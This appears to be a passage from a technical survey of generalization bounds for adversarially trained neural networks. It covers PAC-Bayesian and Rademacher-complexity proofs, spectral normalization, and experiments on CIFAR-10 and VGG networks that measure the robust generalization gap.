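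For Gaussian noise in layers of width h, all the norms ‖U_l‖₂ are at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)) with probability at least one half. The proof can also assume that every layer has the same spectral norm β, because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing another by it leaves the scores unchanged. The largest allowed σ is then of order γ/(LBβ^(L−1)√(h ln(Lh))), and putting it into ‖w‖²/(2σ²) gives the theorem for ordinary error:

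$$L_0(f) \le \widehat L_\gamma(f) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi(f)+\ln\frac{Ln}{\delta}}{\gamma^2 n}}\right), \qquad \Phi(f)=\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_2^2\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}$$

Here ‖W_l‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and Φ is the spectral complexity. The product in Φ is the square of the simplest upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Each term of the sum lies between 1 and h and is largest when the matrix stretches all directions equally. Rescaling the last layer leaves Φ/γ² unchanged if γ scales with the margins.

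The right σ depends on β, which the analyst doesn't know before training. The proof therefore uses a grid of values for β, with one prior for each, and divides δ among them. A finite grid is enough because the theorem is trivially true when β is very small or very large. If β is so small that Bβ^L is at most γ/2, no margin can exceed γ, so the training loss is 1. If β is very large, the complexity term exceeds 1.

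For a network with three orthogonal 100 × 100 weight matrices, inputs of length at most 1, and γ = 1, the largest σ allowed by the constants in the proof of Xiao and colleagues is about 0.0003, while a typical weight is about 0.1. The KL divergence is then about 1.7 billion. It would have to be below about 3,100 for the complexity term to be less than 1 with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The bound is far too large to certify anything about this network, so its use is in comparing how different quantities affect generalization.

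### When the attacked input moves too

The ordinary proof keeps the input x fixed. Under attack, the loss depends on x + δ_w(x), where δ_w(x) is the perturbation that the attack finds for the weights w. Even a little noise in the weights can move this perturbation to the other side of the ball.

A one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose a two-class network has the margin

$$M_w(x') = x'^3 + w x' + 0.5$$

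and the ball around x = 0 runs from −1 to 1. An attack that takes a single gradient step looks only at the slope at x = 0, which is w. For w = 0.001, it moves to −1, where the margin is −0.501, and finds an error. For w = −0.001, it moves to +1, where the margin is 1.499, and reports that all is well. The weight has changed by 0.002 and the margin under attack by 2. No argument that depends on small changes in the weights having small effects can work for this attack without a further assumption.

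Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, made such an assumption. They required the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to have length at least κ for every network in the class, every label and every point within ε of a possible input. (The letter κ stood for a Lipschitz constant in the previous section. Here it is a lower limit on a gradient.) They began with the fast gradient method (FGM), which generalizes FGSM to other norms. In the ℓ2 norm, it moves the input by ε in the direction of the gradient. If two gradients g and g' both have length at least κ, their directions satisfy

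$$\Big\|\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}-\frac{g'}{\|g'\|_2}\Big\|_2 \le \frac{\|g-g'\|_2}{\kappa}$$

so a small change in the gradient moves the attacked point by only a small distance. The gradient itself must also change gradually with the weights. For this reason, Farnia and colleagues assume smooth activations such as tanh, which excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

Their bound has the same form as the one for ordinary error, with B + ε in place of B and a larger spectral complexity:

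$$\Phi_{\text{FGM}}(f) = (1+C)^2\,\Phi(f), \qquad C=\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,S, \qquad S=\Big(\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_2\Big)\sum_{l=1}^L\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|_2$$

S is an upper limit on how fast the gradient of the loss can change with the input. As κ goes to zero, C and the bound both grow without limit. Consider a network with five layers of spectral norm 1, with ε = 0.5. At κ = 0.1, C is 25, which makes the complexity term 26 times as large. At κ = 0.01, the factor is 251.

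Successful training tends to make κ small. With two classes, the length of the cross-entropy gradient is the length of the margin gradient multiplied by 1/(1 + e^M), where M is the margin. At a margin of 10 this factor is about 0.000045, so a network that classifies an input confidently and correctly has almost no loss gradient there. Farnia and colleagues plotted gradient lengths for an AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with the method described below. They read the plot as support for their assumption, but it covers only the training inputs, and the theorem requires a lower limit on the gradient length throughout the balls around all possible inputs.

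For PGD with r steps of size α, the extra term is

$$C_{\text{PGD}}=\frac{\alpha S}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1-q^r}{1-q}, \qquad q=\frac{2\alpha S}{\kappa}$$

When q is below 1, the term stays bounded as the number of steps grows; otherwise it can grow exponentially. In the five-layer example with 15 steps, κ = 0.1 and α = 2ε/15 (the ratio Farnia and colleagues used in their experiments), q is about 6.7 and C is about 10¹². The bound gets worse as the attack takes more steps, although more steps usually bring the attack closer to the true worst point.

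The analysis also covers WRM (Wasserstein risk minimization), an attack with no fixed radius. It subtracts λ/2 times the squared length of the perturbation from the loss and maximizes the difference. If λ is larger than S, the problem has a single maximum that gradient methods can find, and the extra term contains 1/(λ − S) in place of ε/κ.

Each of these theorems covers errors under one attack, so none of them limits the robust error, even when κ is large.

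### Spectral normalization

The bounds suggest keeping the spectral norms small during training. Farnia and colleagues do this by replacing each weight matrix W with

$$\frac{W}{\max\{1,\; \|W\|_2/\beta\}}$$

which leaves W alone if its norm is at most β and otherwise scales it down to β. For convolutional layers, they compute the norm of the whole convolution, whereas an earlier method used the norm of the kernel, the small set of weights that the layer applies across the image. The difference matters because one pixel contributes to many outputs. With β = 1.6, the earlier method left the two convolutional layers of an AlexNet with true norms of 7.72 and 7.45. Its validation accuracy under PGD was 55%, compared with 60% when they controlled the true norms.

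They chose β on 500 held-out images and tested 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, ten of which used no adversarial training. To two decimal places, test accuracy rose in 31 combinations and stayed the same in 11. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy under the attack used in training:

| Network and attack | Training accuracy, before → after | Test accuracy, before → after |
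|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, no attack | 100% → 100% | 79% → 79% |
| AlexNet, FGM, ℓ2 | 98% → 93% | 54% → 63% |
| AlexNet, FGM, ℓ∞ | 100% → 67% | 51% → 56% |
| AlexNet, PGD, ℓ2 | 99% → 92% | 50% → 62% |
| ResNet, PGD, ℓ2 | 99% → 100% | 49% → 55% |

In the third row, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 49 points to 11, but 33 points of that 38-point drop came from lower training accuracy. The ResNet result is better evidence that the method improves generalization, because the network still fitted the training images perfectly and its test accuracy rose by six points. On AlexNet with PGD, spectral normalization also gave higher validation accuracy (60%) than the usual remedies: weight decay (55%), batch normalization (54%) and dropout (52%). With no remedy, validation accuracy was 48%.

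These experiments support using spectral norms as a measure of complexity. They provide little evidence about the factor (1 + C)², because smaller spectral norms also lower Φ, and any bound that contains Φ would lead to the same training method.

### Two minima over the same ball

Xiao and colleagues removed the assumption about κ by bounding the loss at the true worst point. Their key lemma compares the minima of two functions over the same set. Let g and g' be functions on a set A, with minimizers a and a'. Then

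$$\Big|\min_A g-\min_A g'\Big| \le \max\big\{\,|g(a)-g'(a)|,\; |g(a')-g'(a')|\,\big\}$$

The proof takes two lines. Since a minimizes g, g(a) is at most g(a'), and since a' minimizes g', g'(a') is at most g'(a). Therefore

$$g(a)-g'(a') \le g(a')-g'(a') \qquad\text{and}\qquad g'(a')-g(a) \le g'(a)-g(a)$$

and one of the two left sides is the absolute difference between the minima.

The proof works even if the points a and a' are far apart, because it only compares the two functions at the same point, where the ordinary perturbation bound applies. In the cubic example, the two margin functions differ by at most 0.002 anywhere in the ball, so their minima also differ by at most 0.002. The true minima, both at x' = −1, are −0.501 and −0.499, while the margins that the gradient step found differ by 2.

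The proof needs the set A to be the same for both functions. The inequality g(a) ≤ g(a') is guaranteed only if a' belongs to the set over which g is minimized. One can treat an attack as minimizing over a set that contains only the point it returns, but this set changes with the weights. After the weights change, the new point need not belong to the old set, so the inequality may fail.

The argument also needs the true smallest margin in the ball. If an attack always came within η of that margin, the argument would still work with η added to the right side, but nobody has an efficient attack with this guarantee for deep networks. The robust margin loss avoids both problems by definition, because its ball doesn't depend on the weights and its margin is the smallest in the ball.

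The lemma applies to a single number such as the margin, and nothing similar holds for the list of scores at the worst point. Suppose the ball again runs from −1 to 1, the rival class has the score 5x', and the true class has the score 5x' + 1 − x'² + wx'. The margin is 1 − x'² + wx'. When w changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the smallest margin stays at −0.001, but the worst point moves from −1 to +1 and both scores at that point rise by about 10. Farnia and colleagues had tried to bound the change in the scores. Xiao and colleagues suspect that no reasonable bound on it exists without extra assumptions, and they rewrote the proof in terms of margins to avoid needing one.

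### From the lemma to the theorem

For a fixed pair of classes, the margin is the difference of two scores, so noise in the weights changes it by at most twice the change in the score vector. Every point of an ℓ2 ball around an input of length at most B has length at most B + ε. With the lemma, this gives

$$\big|RM_{w+u}(x,y)-RM_w(x,y)\big| \le 2e\,(B+\varepsilon)\Big(\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_2\Big)\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2}$$

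The robust margin is the minimum of f(x')_y − f(x')_j over all pairs of a point x' in the ball and a rival class j. This set of pairs doesn't depend on the weights either, so the maximum over rival classes causes no difficulty.

Now choose σ so that, with probability at least one half, the noise moves every robust margin by less than γ/2. Discard the noise vectors that move some robust margin further, and write w̃ for the noisy weights that remain. If the fixed network has a robust margin of at most 0 on some input, the noisy network has one below γ/2. If the noisy network has a robust margin of at most γ/2, the fixed network has one below γ. Hence

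$$R_0(f_w) \le R_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \widehat R_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w}) \le \widehat R_\gamma(f_w)$$

For example, with γ = 1, a new input's robust margin of −0.1 stays below 0.4 under the noise, so the loss at 0.5 still counts the input as a failure. A training input's robust margin of 1.2 stays above 0.7, so the loss at 0.5 doesn't count that input.

The PAC-Bayes theorem works for any loss between 0 and 1, so it connects the two middle quantities, the noisy network's loss on new data and on the sample. Discarding part of the noise changes the KL divergence from KL to at most 2(KL + 1), which affects only the constants. The result is

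$$R_0(f_w) \le \widehat R_\gamma(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{6n}{\delta}}{n-1}}$$

The choice of σ and the grid of priors are the same as before, with B + ε in place of B. The main theorem of Xiao and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ReLU network with L layers of width at most h satisfies

$$R_0(f) \le \widehat R_\gamma(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi(f)+\ln\frac{Ln}{\delta}}{\gamma^2 n}}\right)$$

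Setting ε to zero recovers the bound on ordinary error. The robust error is at least as large as the error under any single attack, so the training term is larger than that of Farnia and colleagues, but the complexity term is still smaller.

### How little the ball adds

In the example with three orthogonal matrices, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 raises the KL divergence by 21% and the complexity term by about 10%. For CIFAR-10 images with pixels between 0 and 1, B can be as large as 55.4, so an ℓ2 ball of radius 128/255 raises the complexity term by less than 1%. For an ℓp ball with p above 2, the theorem measures B in the ℓp norm and multiplies B + ε by d^(1/2 − 1/p). For CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 therefore raises this factor from 55.4 to 57.2, or about 3%.

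The Lipschitz certificate of the previous section also turns an ordinary margin bound into a robust one, but it raises the margin threshold on the training sample. If the only known bound on the Lipschitz constant is the product of the spectral norms, and that product is 1,024, a radius of 0.1 raises the threshold by 145, and few training inputs will have margins that large. The theorem of Xiao and colleagues contains the same product, but only in the complexity term, which shrinks as the sample grows.

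Xiao and colleagues conclude that the extra terms that made the known bounds for robust error before 2023 larger than those for ordinary error came only from the methods of proof. Those terms had been a possible explanation for why robust generalization is so much worse in practice. They think that adversarial training produces networks with a larger Φ relative to the margins, and that this likely contributes to the gap. The theorem shows that a bound doesn't need κ, but it can't identify the cause of the gap, because two upper bounds can be almost equal while the quantities they bound are far apart, and on real networks these bounds are many orders of magnitude above 1.

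### Residual networks and other perturbation sets

The lemma on minima doesn't depend on the architecture. If the margins of a network change little when its weights do, for every input up to a certain length, the robust margins change just as little. Xiao and colleagues apply this to a simplified residual network, where each layer after the first adds its input to its output:

$$f^{(l)} = W_l\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f^{(l-1)}\big)+f^{(l-1)}$$

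Such a layer can multiply distances by up to ‖W_l‖₂ + 1, so the spectral complexity becomes

$$\Phi_{\text{res}}(f)=\prod_{l=1}^L\big(\|W_l\|_2+1\big)^2\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\big(\|W_l\|_2+1\big)^2}$$

For ten layers of spectral norm 1, this is 4⁹, or about 262,000, times the value for a plain network with the same weights.

The proof for plain networks first rescales the layers to equal spectral norms. This step doesn't carry over directly to residual networks because rescaling would change their scores, and Xiao and colleagues don't say how they replace it. Farnia and colleagues solved the same problem for smooth activations by assuming that no layer's norm is more than a factor of M away from the geometric mean. They then used a separate grid for each layer, which adds a term of order L ln(Ln ln M). The same fix probably works here.

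A second extension replaces the ball with any set C(x) of allowed inputs. The original proof uses the definition of the ball only once, to show that every point in it has length at most B + ε. If every point in every set C(x) has length at most D, the theorem therefore holds with D in place of B + ε. The sets needn't be convex or connected, or even contain x. The proof requires only that they don't depend on the weights and that the loss counts a failure whenever any point in the set fails.

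This generality also means that the complexity term hardly depends on the adversary's strength. For CIFAR-10, D would be no larger than 55.4 even if the adversary could replace each image with any other valid image, and B can already be that large. No classifier could do well against such an adversary, but the bound would still hold because the robust margin loss on the training sample would be very high. Enlarging the set therefore affects the bound almost entirely through the training term.

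### Noise that differs between weights

All of these proofs add independent noise of equal size to every weight, although a network may be far more sensitive to some changes than to others. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* lets the noise vary by direction. It starts from a sensitivity matrix A, chosen so that the noise u changes no score by more than ‖Au‖₂. It then picks the noise covariance σ²R that minimizes an upper bound on the KL divergence, which gives

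$$R=\Big(I+\frac{65\,\|w\|_2^2}{\gamma^2}A^{\top}A\Big)^{-1}$$

after rounding the constant. Directions that don't affect the scores keep the full variance σ², and sensitive directions get less.

The gain depends on the structure that A may have. The proof with equal noise has the factor h ln(Lh) in front of Φ. This factor falls to K if the network has only K directions that matter in each layer, and rises to h² if A has to allow for the worst case in every direction. For ten layers of width 1,000 and ten classes, the factor is about 9,200 with equal noise, 10 in the low-rank case and 1,000,000 in the worst case. The low-rank bound is about 30 times smaller than the equal-noise bound, and the worst-case bound is about ten times larger.

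The framework's general bound is for the standard margin loss. The lemma on minima should extend it to the robust margin loss, with B + ε in place of B, as long as the condition on A holds for every input of length up to B + ε.

Jin and colleagues work with the robust margin loss directly and build on the lemma of Xiao and colleagues. They let the noise in different weights be correlated, with a correlation matrix R_l for each layer. In their bound, the numerator under the square root contains

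$$(B+\varepsilon)^2\,\Phi(f)\Big(\sum_{l=1}^L \|R_l^c\|_2^{1/2}+\|R_l^r\|_2^{1/2}\Big)^2-\sum_{l=1}^L\ln\det R_l$$

up to a constant factor on the first term. The matrices R_l^c and R_l^r describe the correlations between the columns and between the rows of the noise. For independent noise, both have norm h and the determinant is 1, which gives back the factor L²h of the earlier theorem.

Correlations can only increase this expression. They lower the determinant, which makes −ln det R_l positive, and they can't reduce the norms of R_l^c and R_l^r below h. Independent noise therefore gives the smallest bound, and the analyst is free to choose it. So for a given network, the theorem doesn't improve on that of Xiao and colleagues, except possibly in constants and logarithms.

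Jin and colleagues use the theorem instead to motivate a training penalty called S2O (second-order statistics optimization). They treat the trained weights as uncertain and estimate the correlations from the curvature of the loss. Computing them in full would take terabytes of memory for a layer of 1,000 units, so they approximate them using the activations that enter the layer. S2O takes the inverse covariance matrix of these activations, scales its diagonal to 1, and adds α times the sum of its squared entries to the training loss, for both clean and attacked inputs. To save time, they apply the penalty only to the last layer. Because of these approximations, the experiments test the penalty much more than the theorem.

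On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, S2O raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 82.4% to 83.7% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 55.1%. Training took about 20% longer. Accuracy under PGD also rose by 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.9 points on SVHN. For two vision transformers on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.2 and 3.4 points.

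Gains under AutoAttack were often smaller than under PGD, and some were negative. When Jin and colleagues added S2O to a strong combination of TRADES and another method on a wide ResNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 59.7% to 61.1%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 56.2% to 55.9%. They also varied the weight α of the penalty on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| α | PGD accuracy, training | PGD accuracy, test | Gap (points) | AutoAttack accuracy, test |
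|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 62.3% | 52.8% | 9.6 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 62.0% | 53.8% | 8.2 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 61.5% | 55.1% | 6.4 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 60.3% | 54.6% | 5.7 | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 59.4% | 54.2% | 5.1 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 58.4% | 52.9% | 5.5 | 46.7% |

The network with α = 0.3 has the narrowest gap in the table. Its accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the unpenalized network's under PGD but 0.6 points lower under AutoAttack, which gives the tighter upper bound on true robust accuracy for both networks.

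## Rademacher bounds for deep networks and the measured gap

The PAC-Bayesian theorem of 2023 has almost the same complexity term for a network's robust error as for its ordinary error. Research on adversarial Rademacher complexity reached a similar result less directly. Yin and colleagues and Khim and Loh had bounds for linear classifiers in 2018 but left deep networks as an open problem. Jiancong Xiao, the 2023 paper's first author, wrote two of the papers that addressed it, each with different co-authors. One appeared online in 2022 and in a journal in 2026, and the other in 2024. The journal version also uses measurements on 88 trained networks to explain why adversarially trained networks do so badly on new images.

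### Why layer-by-layer proofs fail

Ordinary proofs handle a deep network one layer at a time. In a method called layer peeling, the proof replaces the top weight matrix with M_L, the largest Frobenius norm it may have. It then removes the activation function below at the cost of a factor of 2, which leaves the complexity of a network with L − 1 layers. Repeating this down to the first layer gives a bound of order

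$$\frac{B\,2^L \prod_{j=1}^L M_j}{\sqrt n}$$

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir later reduced 2^L to √L by peeling inside a logarithm.

Each step relies on the smaller network and the larger one having the same inputs, which is no longer true under attack. Suppose the ball runs from −1 to 1, the true class is +1, the lower layers pass x' on unchanged, and the top layer multiplies it by w. The lower layers alone have their smallest margin at x' = −1, but with w = −1 the whole network has its smallest margin at x' = +1. Peeling off the top layer then leaves the lower layers evaluated at +1, where their margin is largest. The result isn't the adversarial complexity of the smaller network, so the proof can't repeat the step.

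The other standard method uses a cover, which is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within some distance ζ, measured on the sample, of one on the list. A short list means a small Rademacher complexity. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky built such a list in 2017 by covering the outputs of each layer in turn, treating the outputs of the layer below as fixed. Under attack those outputs aren't fixed, because they depend on the worst input, which depends on every layer, including those not yet covered.

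### Exact attacks and surrogate losses

In 2020, Awasthi and colleagues directly analysed the optimal attack on two-class networks with one hidden layer. Their general bound has an extra factor of about √(dh), where d is the input dimension and h is the number of hidden units. For CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 hidden units, this factor is about 1,750. They removed the dependence on width only under further assumptions about ReLU networks and their weights. For deeper networks, nobody has a usable formula for the worst point in the norm ball.

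Other researchers replaced the worst-case loss with a surrogate that contains no maximum over the ball:

- Khim and Loh's tree transformation moves the maximization inside the network, so that different units can face different worst points. Interval bound propagation is loose for the same reason. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, point out that the looseness grows exponentially with depth.
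- Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite program (SDP), a type of convex optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. Its solution gives a penalty, which they subtract from the margin. The penalty depends on the weights but not on the input, as in the linear case, and the method covers only ℓ∞ balls and one hidden layer.
- Gao and Wang (2021) used the loss at the point that FGSM finds. They had to assume that the loss gradient never gets shorter than some κ, much as Farnia and colleagues did.

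The tree and SDP surrogates are never below the true worst-case loss, so they do give valid bounds on the robust error of new data. Let S(f) be the expected worst-case ramp loss, U(f) the expected surrogate loss, and let hats mark averages over the training sample. Then

$$S(f) \le U(f) \le \widehat U(f) + 2\,\mathfrak R_U + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where 𝕽_U is the complexity of the surrogate losses. Subtracting Ŝ(f) from both ends gives a bound on the robust generalization gap, but that bound contains the difference Û(f) − Ŝ(f), which measures how loose the surrogate is on the training sample. Suppose the worst-case training loss is 5%, the surrogate training loss is 60% and the last two terms add 3 points. The robust loss on new data is then at most 63%, which may be useful to know. The gap is at most 58 points, but 55 of those come from the looseness of the surrogate and would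 remain however much data one collected. The 3 points limit the gap of the surrogate, not that of the robust loss.

The FGSM loss can't provide either guarantee because, like the result of any attack, it is never above the worst-case loss.

### Covering the weights

In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao and colleagues bounded the complexity of the worst-case loss itself. Their proof starts from the same inequality between two minima as the PAC-Bayesian proof. Here it means that the worst-case losses of two networks differ by no more than their ordinary losses do at x̄, the worst point of whichever network has the higher worst-case loss. Xiao and colleagues call x̄ the intermediate adversarial example.

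The point x̄ still changes with the pair of networks, so they can't cover layer outputs as Bartlett and colleagues did. They cover the weights instead. For example, let f(x) = wx with |w| ≤ 1, an input of size 1, and ε = 0.1. Inputs in the ball have size at most 1.1, so if two weights differ by at most 0.01/1.1, their scores differ by at most 0.01 everywhere in the ball, including at x̄. About 110 evenly spaced weights cover the whole class to within 0.01, compared with 100 without an adversary.

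For a deep network, the proof chooses a finite grid of matrices for each layer, so that every allowed W_j is within δ_j of a grid matrix in Frobenius norm. It then replaces the layers of a network with grid matrices one at a time. Replacing layer j changes the output at any point of an ℓ2 ball by at most

$$(B+\varepsilon)\,\delta_j \prod_{k\neq j} M_k$$

and the total change is at most the sum over the layers. This holds throughout the ball, so the proof never has to locate x̄. For balls in an ℓp norm with p ≤ 2, the resulting bound on the complexity of the worst-case ramp losses is

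$$\mathfrak R \le \frac{48\,(B+\varepsilon)}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\ln(3L)\sum_{j=1}^L h_j h_{j-1}}\;\prod_{j=1}^L M_j$$

where h_j is the width of layer j and h_0 = d. With h as the largest width, this is of order (B + ε) h √(L ln L) ∏M_j / (γ√n). For one hidden layer, it improves on the general bound of Awasthi and colleagues by a factor of √(log n).

A 100 × 100 weight matrix has 10,000 entries, so covering the possible matrices with a grid spaced at 1% of the largest norm can take up to 300^10,000 matrices. The logarithm of that number is about 57,000 and depends on the number of entries, which is why the width h appears in the bound.

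The bound is also very large. For the network with three orthogonal 100 × 100 matrices from the previous section, at γ = 1 and with 50,000 examples, the complexity term in the bound on robust error is about 110,000 even at ε = 0. The PAC-Bayesian theorem gives about 740. Both values exceed 1, so neither limits an error rate. Much of the difference between them comes from the product of Frobenius norms, which is 10³ here, while the product of spectral norms is 1.

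Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (B + ε)∏M_j/√n. They use the identity as the activation function and give each layer above the first a single nonzero entry of size M_j. The network then computes a linear function whose weight vector can be as long as ∏M_j, so the linear lower bound applies. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of h√(L ln L), which is about 4,800 for ten layers of width 1,000. The true dependence on depth and width could lie anywhere between the two. As in the linear case, the lower bound concerns the complexity of robust margins, so it doesn't show that any trained network generalizes badly.

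### Covering the ball

Mustafa and colleagues cover the perturbations instead of the weights. They assume the loss changes by at most Λ per unit of distance as the input moves through the ball. If every perturbation is within ζ/(2Λ) of one on a finite list, the largest loss over the list is within ζ/2 of the largest loss in the ball. They then treat each combination of a training input and a listed perturbation as a separate training example. Computing the loss on one of these examples requires no maximization, so any ordinary covering bound applies.

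The ordinary bounds depend on the size of the enlarged sample only through the square root of its logarithm. A list with 17 values for each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image contains 17^3072 perturbations, and the square root of the logarithm of that number is about 93, compared with 3.3 for the 50,000 original images. In general this term grows as √d. The bound has another √d if the analyst measures inputs in the ℓ2 norm and perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm.

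In return, the bound grows only logarithmically with the width of the layers and the number of classes K, if the norms of the weights stay fixed. Yin and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers grows as K√K. Even so, Mustafa and colleagues recommend the older bounds for linear classifiers when K is below √d, where d is the input dimension (√d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images). They also prove that if the worst-case training loss is zero under a smoothed ramp loss, the bound on the loss for new data shrinks at about 1/n instead of 1/√n.

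### A margin that covers every layer

The product of norms enters all these bounds because a small change in one layer of a deep network can change the output margin greatly. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification via an All-Layer Margin*, avoid the product by replacing the output margin with an all-layer margin. This is the smallest total perturbation, spread over all the layers, that makes the network misclassify the input. They scale the perturbation at each layer by the length of the signal entering that layer.

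In a chain of ten layers that each multiply a positive number by 2, the input 1 gives an output margin of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If one of the weights drops to 1.9, the output margin falls by about 51. A perturbation has to cancel one of the weights completely to change the sign of the output, so the all-layer margin is 2 before the drop and 1.9 after it. In general, changing the layers moves the all-layer margin by at most the square root of the sum of the squared changes, because the perturbations can make up the difference between the old layers and the new ones. The complexity of the all-layer margin is therefore a sum over layers, not a product.

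For the robust version, Wei and Ma take m, the smallest all-layer margin in the ball around each training input. Up to logarithmic factors and small terms, a network with zero robust training error satisfies

$$R_0(f) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\sum_{l} C_l}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{m(x_i,y_i)^2}}$$

where C_l measures the complexity of layer l. The all-layer margin is hard to compute, so for smooth activations they bound it from below using the output margin, the lengths of the hidden signals, and the sensitivity of later layers to earlier ones. The robust bound needs the worst values of these quantities in each ball, which an attack can only estimate. The condition of zero robust training error is just as hard to verify.

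The idea does lead to a better training method. Wei and Ma perturbed the hidden layers as well as the input during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust error fell from 48.75% to 45.94% for a 16-layer wide ResNet and from 45.47% to 42.38% for a 28-layer one. They measured robust error using 50-step PGD with ten random restarts, and reported the best validation error from a single training run.

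Wei and Ma, Mustafa and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues each claim the first direct result for deep networks. Xiao and colleagues' claim is narrower than the other two because it concerns adversarial Rademacher complexity, which Wei and Ma don't bound.

### Matching the ordinary bound

The 2022 bounds still had factors of width or dimension that the best ordinary bounds lack. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, removed these factors by using a much shorter list of matrices. Suppose the absolute values of a weight matrix's entries add up to at most a. By Maurey's sparsification lemma, some average of k matrices, each with a single nonzero entry of a or −a, is within a/√k of the weight matrix in Frobenius norm. An h × h layer has 2h² such single-entry matrices, so there are at most (2h²)^k averages. The logarithm of the list's length is therefore at most k ln(2h²), where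 k depends on the required precision but not on the number of entries.

The published argument has a gap. It defines a "uniform cover" as a list that contains a good approximation to every matrix at every input, but it lets the approximation vary with the input. That isn't enough, because the intermediate adversarial example depends in turn on the approximation chosen. For example, in the disc of radius 1 around the origin, a fine list of unit vectors contains, for every point, one that is almost perpendicular to it and so scores almost the same there as the zero vector. But the smallest margin over the disc is −1 for every unit vector and 0 for the zero vector. The gap is easy to close by sparsifying the weight matrix itself, as described above, which gives one average that works for all inputs and keeps the list the same length.

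The resulting bound on the robust generalization gap is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\tilde B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L s_j\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^L \big(a_j/s_j\big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

where s_j is the largest spectral norm allowed for layer j, a_j is the largest sum of absolute entries, and B̃ is the largest Euclidean length of any point in the balls around the training inputs. Replacing B̃ with B gives the bound on ordinary error from the first version of the 2017 paper by Bartlett and colleagues.

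Their second version replaces a_j with a smaller quantity, the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows. Xiao and colleagues call the difference minor, although by their own inequality it can be a factor of √d. The claim that width enters only through a logarithm can also mislead, because a_j itself usually grows with width. For an orthogonal 100 × 100 matrix, a_j lies between 100 and 1,000. With three of these matrices, the bound is between about 2 and 23 before constants and logarithms, far smaller than 110,000 but still too large to constrain an error rate.

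### Where the dimension went

Yin and colleagues proved that for an ℓ∞ ball and weights limited in the ℓ2 norm, the adversarial complexity of linear classifiers must contain a term that grows as √d. *Bridging the Gap* has a robust bound that matches the ordinary one. The two results agree, because the √d is inside B̃. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball is √d·ε from its centre in Euclidean distance, so

$$\tilde B \le B + \sqrt d\,\varepsilon$$

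For linear classifiers, adding the clean term BW/√n to Yin and colleagues' term gives (B + √d ε)W/√n, which has the same form. Whether the bounds also match numerically depends on how √d ε compares with B.

For images with pixels between 0 and 1, the ball adds about 3% at ε = 8/255, as it did in the linear bound, because B can be as large as √d. If the largest image norm in the dataset were half that, the ball would add about 6%. The other √d in Mustafa and colleagues' bound, which comes from counting perturbations, disappears in the 2024 proof.

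### The 88 networks

If the ball adds so little to the bound, something else has to account for the measured gap. In the journal version of their 2022 paper, Xiao and colleagues looked for it in the weights. They trained 88 networks from the VGG family of convolutional networks, which have 11 to 19 layers of weights, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each network trained for 200 epochs. For adversarial training they used 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and they tested with 40 steps. These are the results for the 19-layer network, VGG-19, on CIFAR-10:

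| Training and test images | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, clean images | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Standard training, PGD | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The gap in the second row is zero only because the standard network fails on every attacked image in both the training and test sets. In the last row, PGD may have missed errors on both the training and the test images, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 58.90 points. The near-zero training error indicates that training continued long enough for robust overfitting to contribute to the gap.

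To compare the rows, they split each bound into two factors. The first, the norm ratio, is the product of the Frobenius norms divided by the margin, and it depends on the trained network. For the margin, they used the 5th percentile over the training images, measured on PGD examples for the adversarially trained networks. The second factor, C, contains everything fixed before training (n, L, h, B and ε). The adversarially trained networks consistently had larger norm products and smaller margins, so their norm ratios were larger.

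In the table, the clean gap rises from 10.45 to 26.34 points when the network is trained adversarially, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the norm ratio. The adversarially trained network's gap rises further, to 58.90 points, under attack, which they attribute to C. They conclude that robust generalization is difficult for both reasons. Better training might reduce the norm ratio, but they call C unavoidable.

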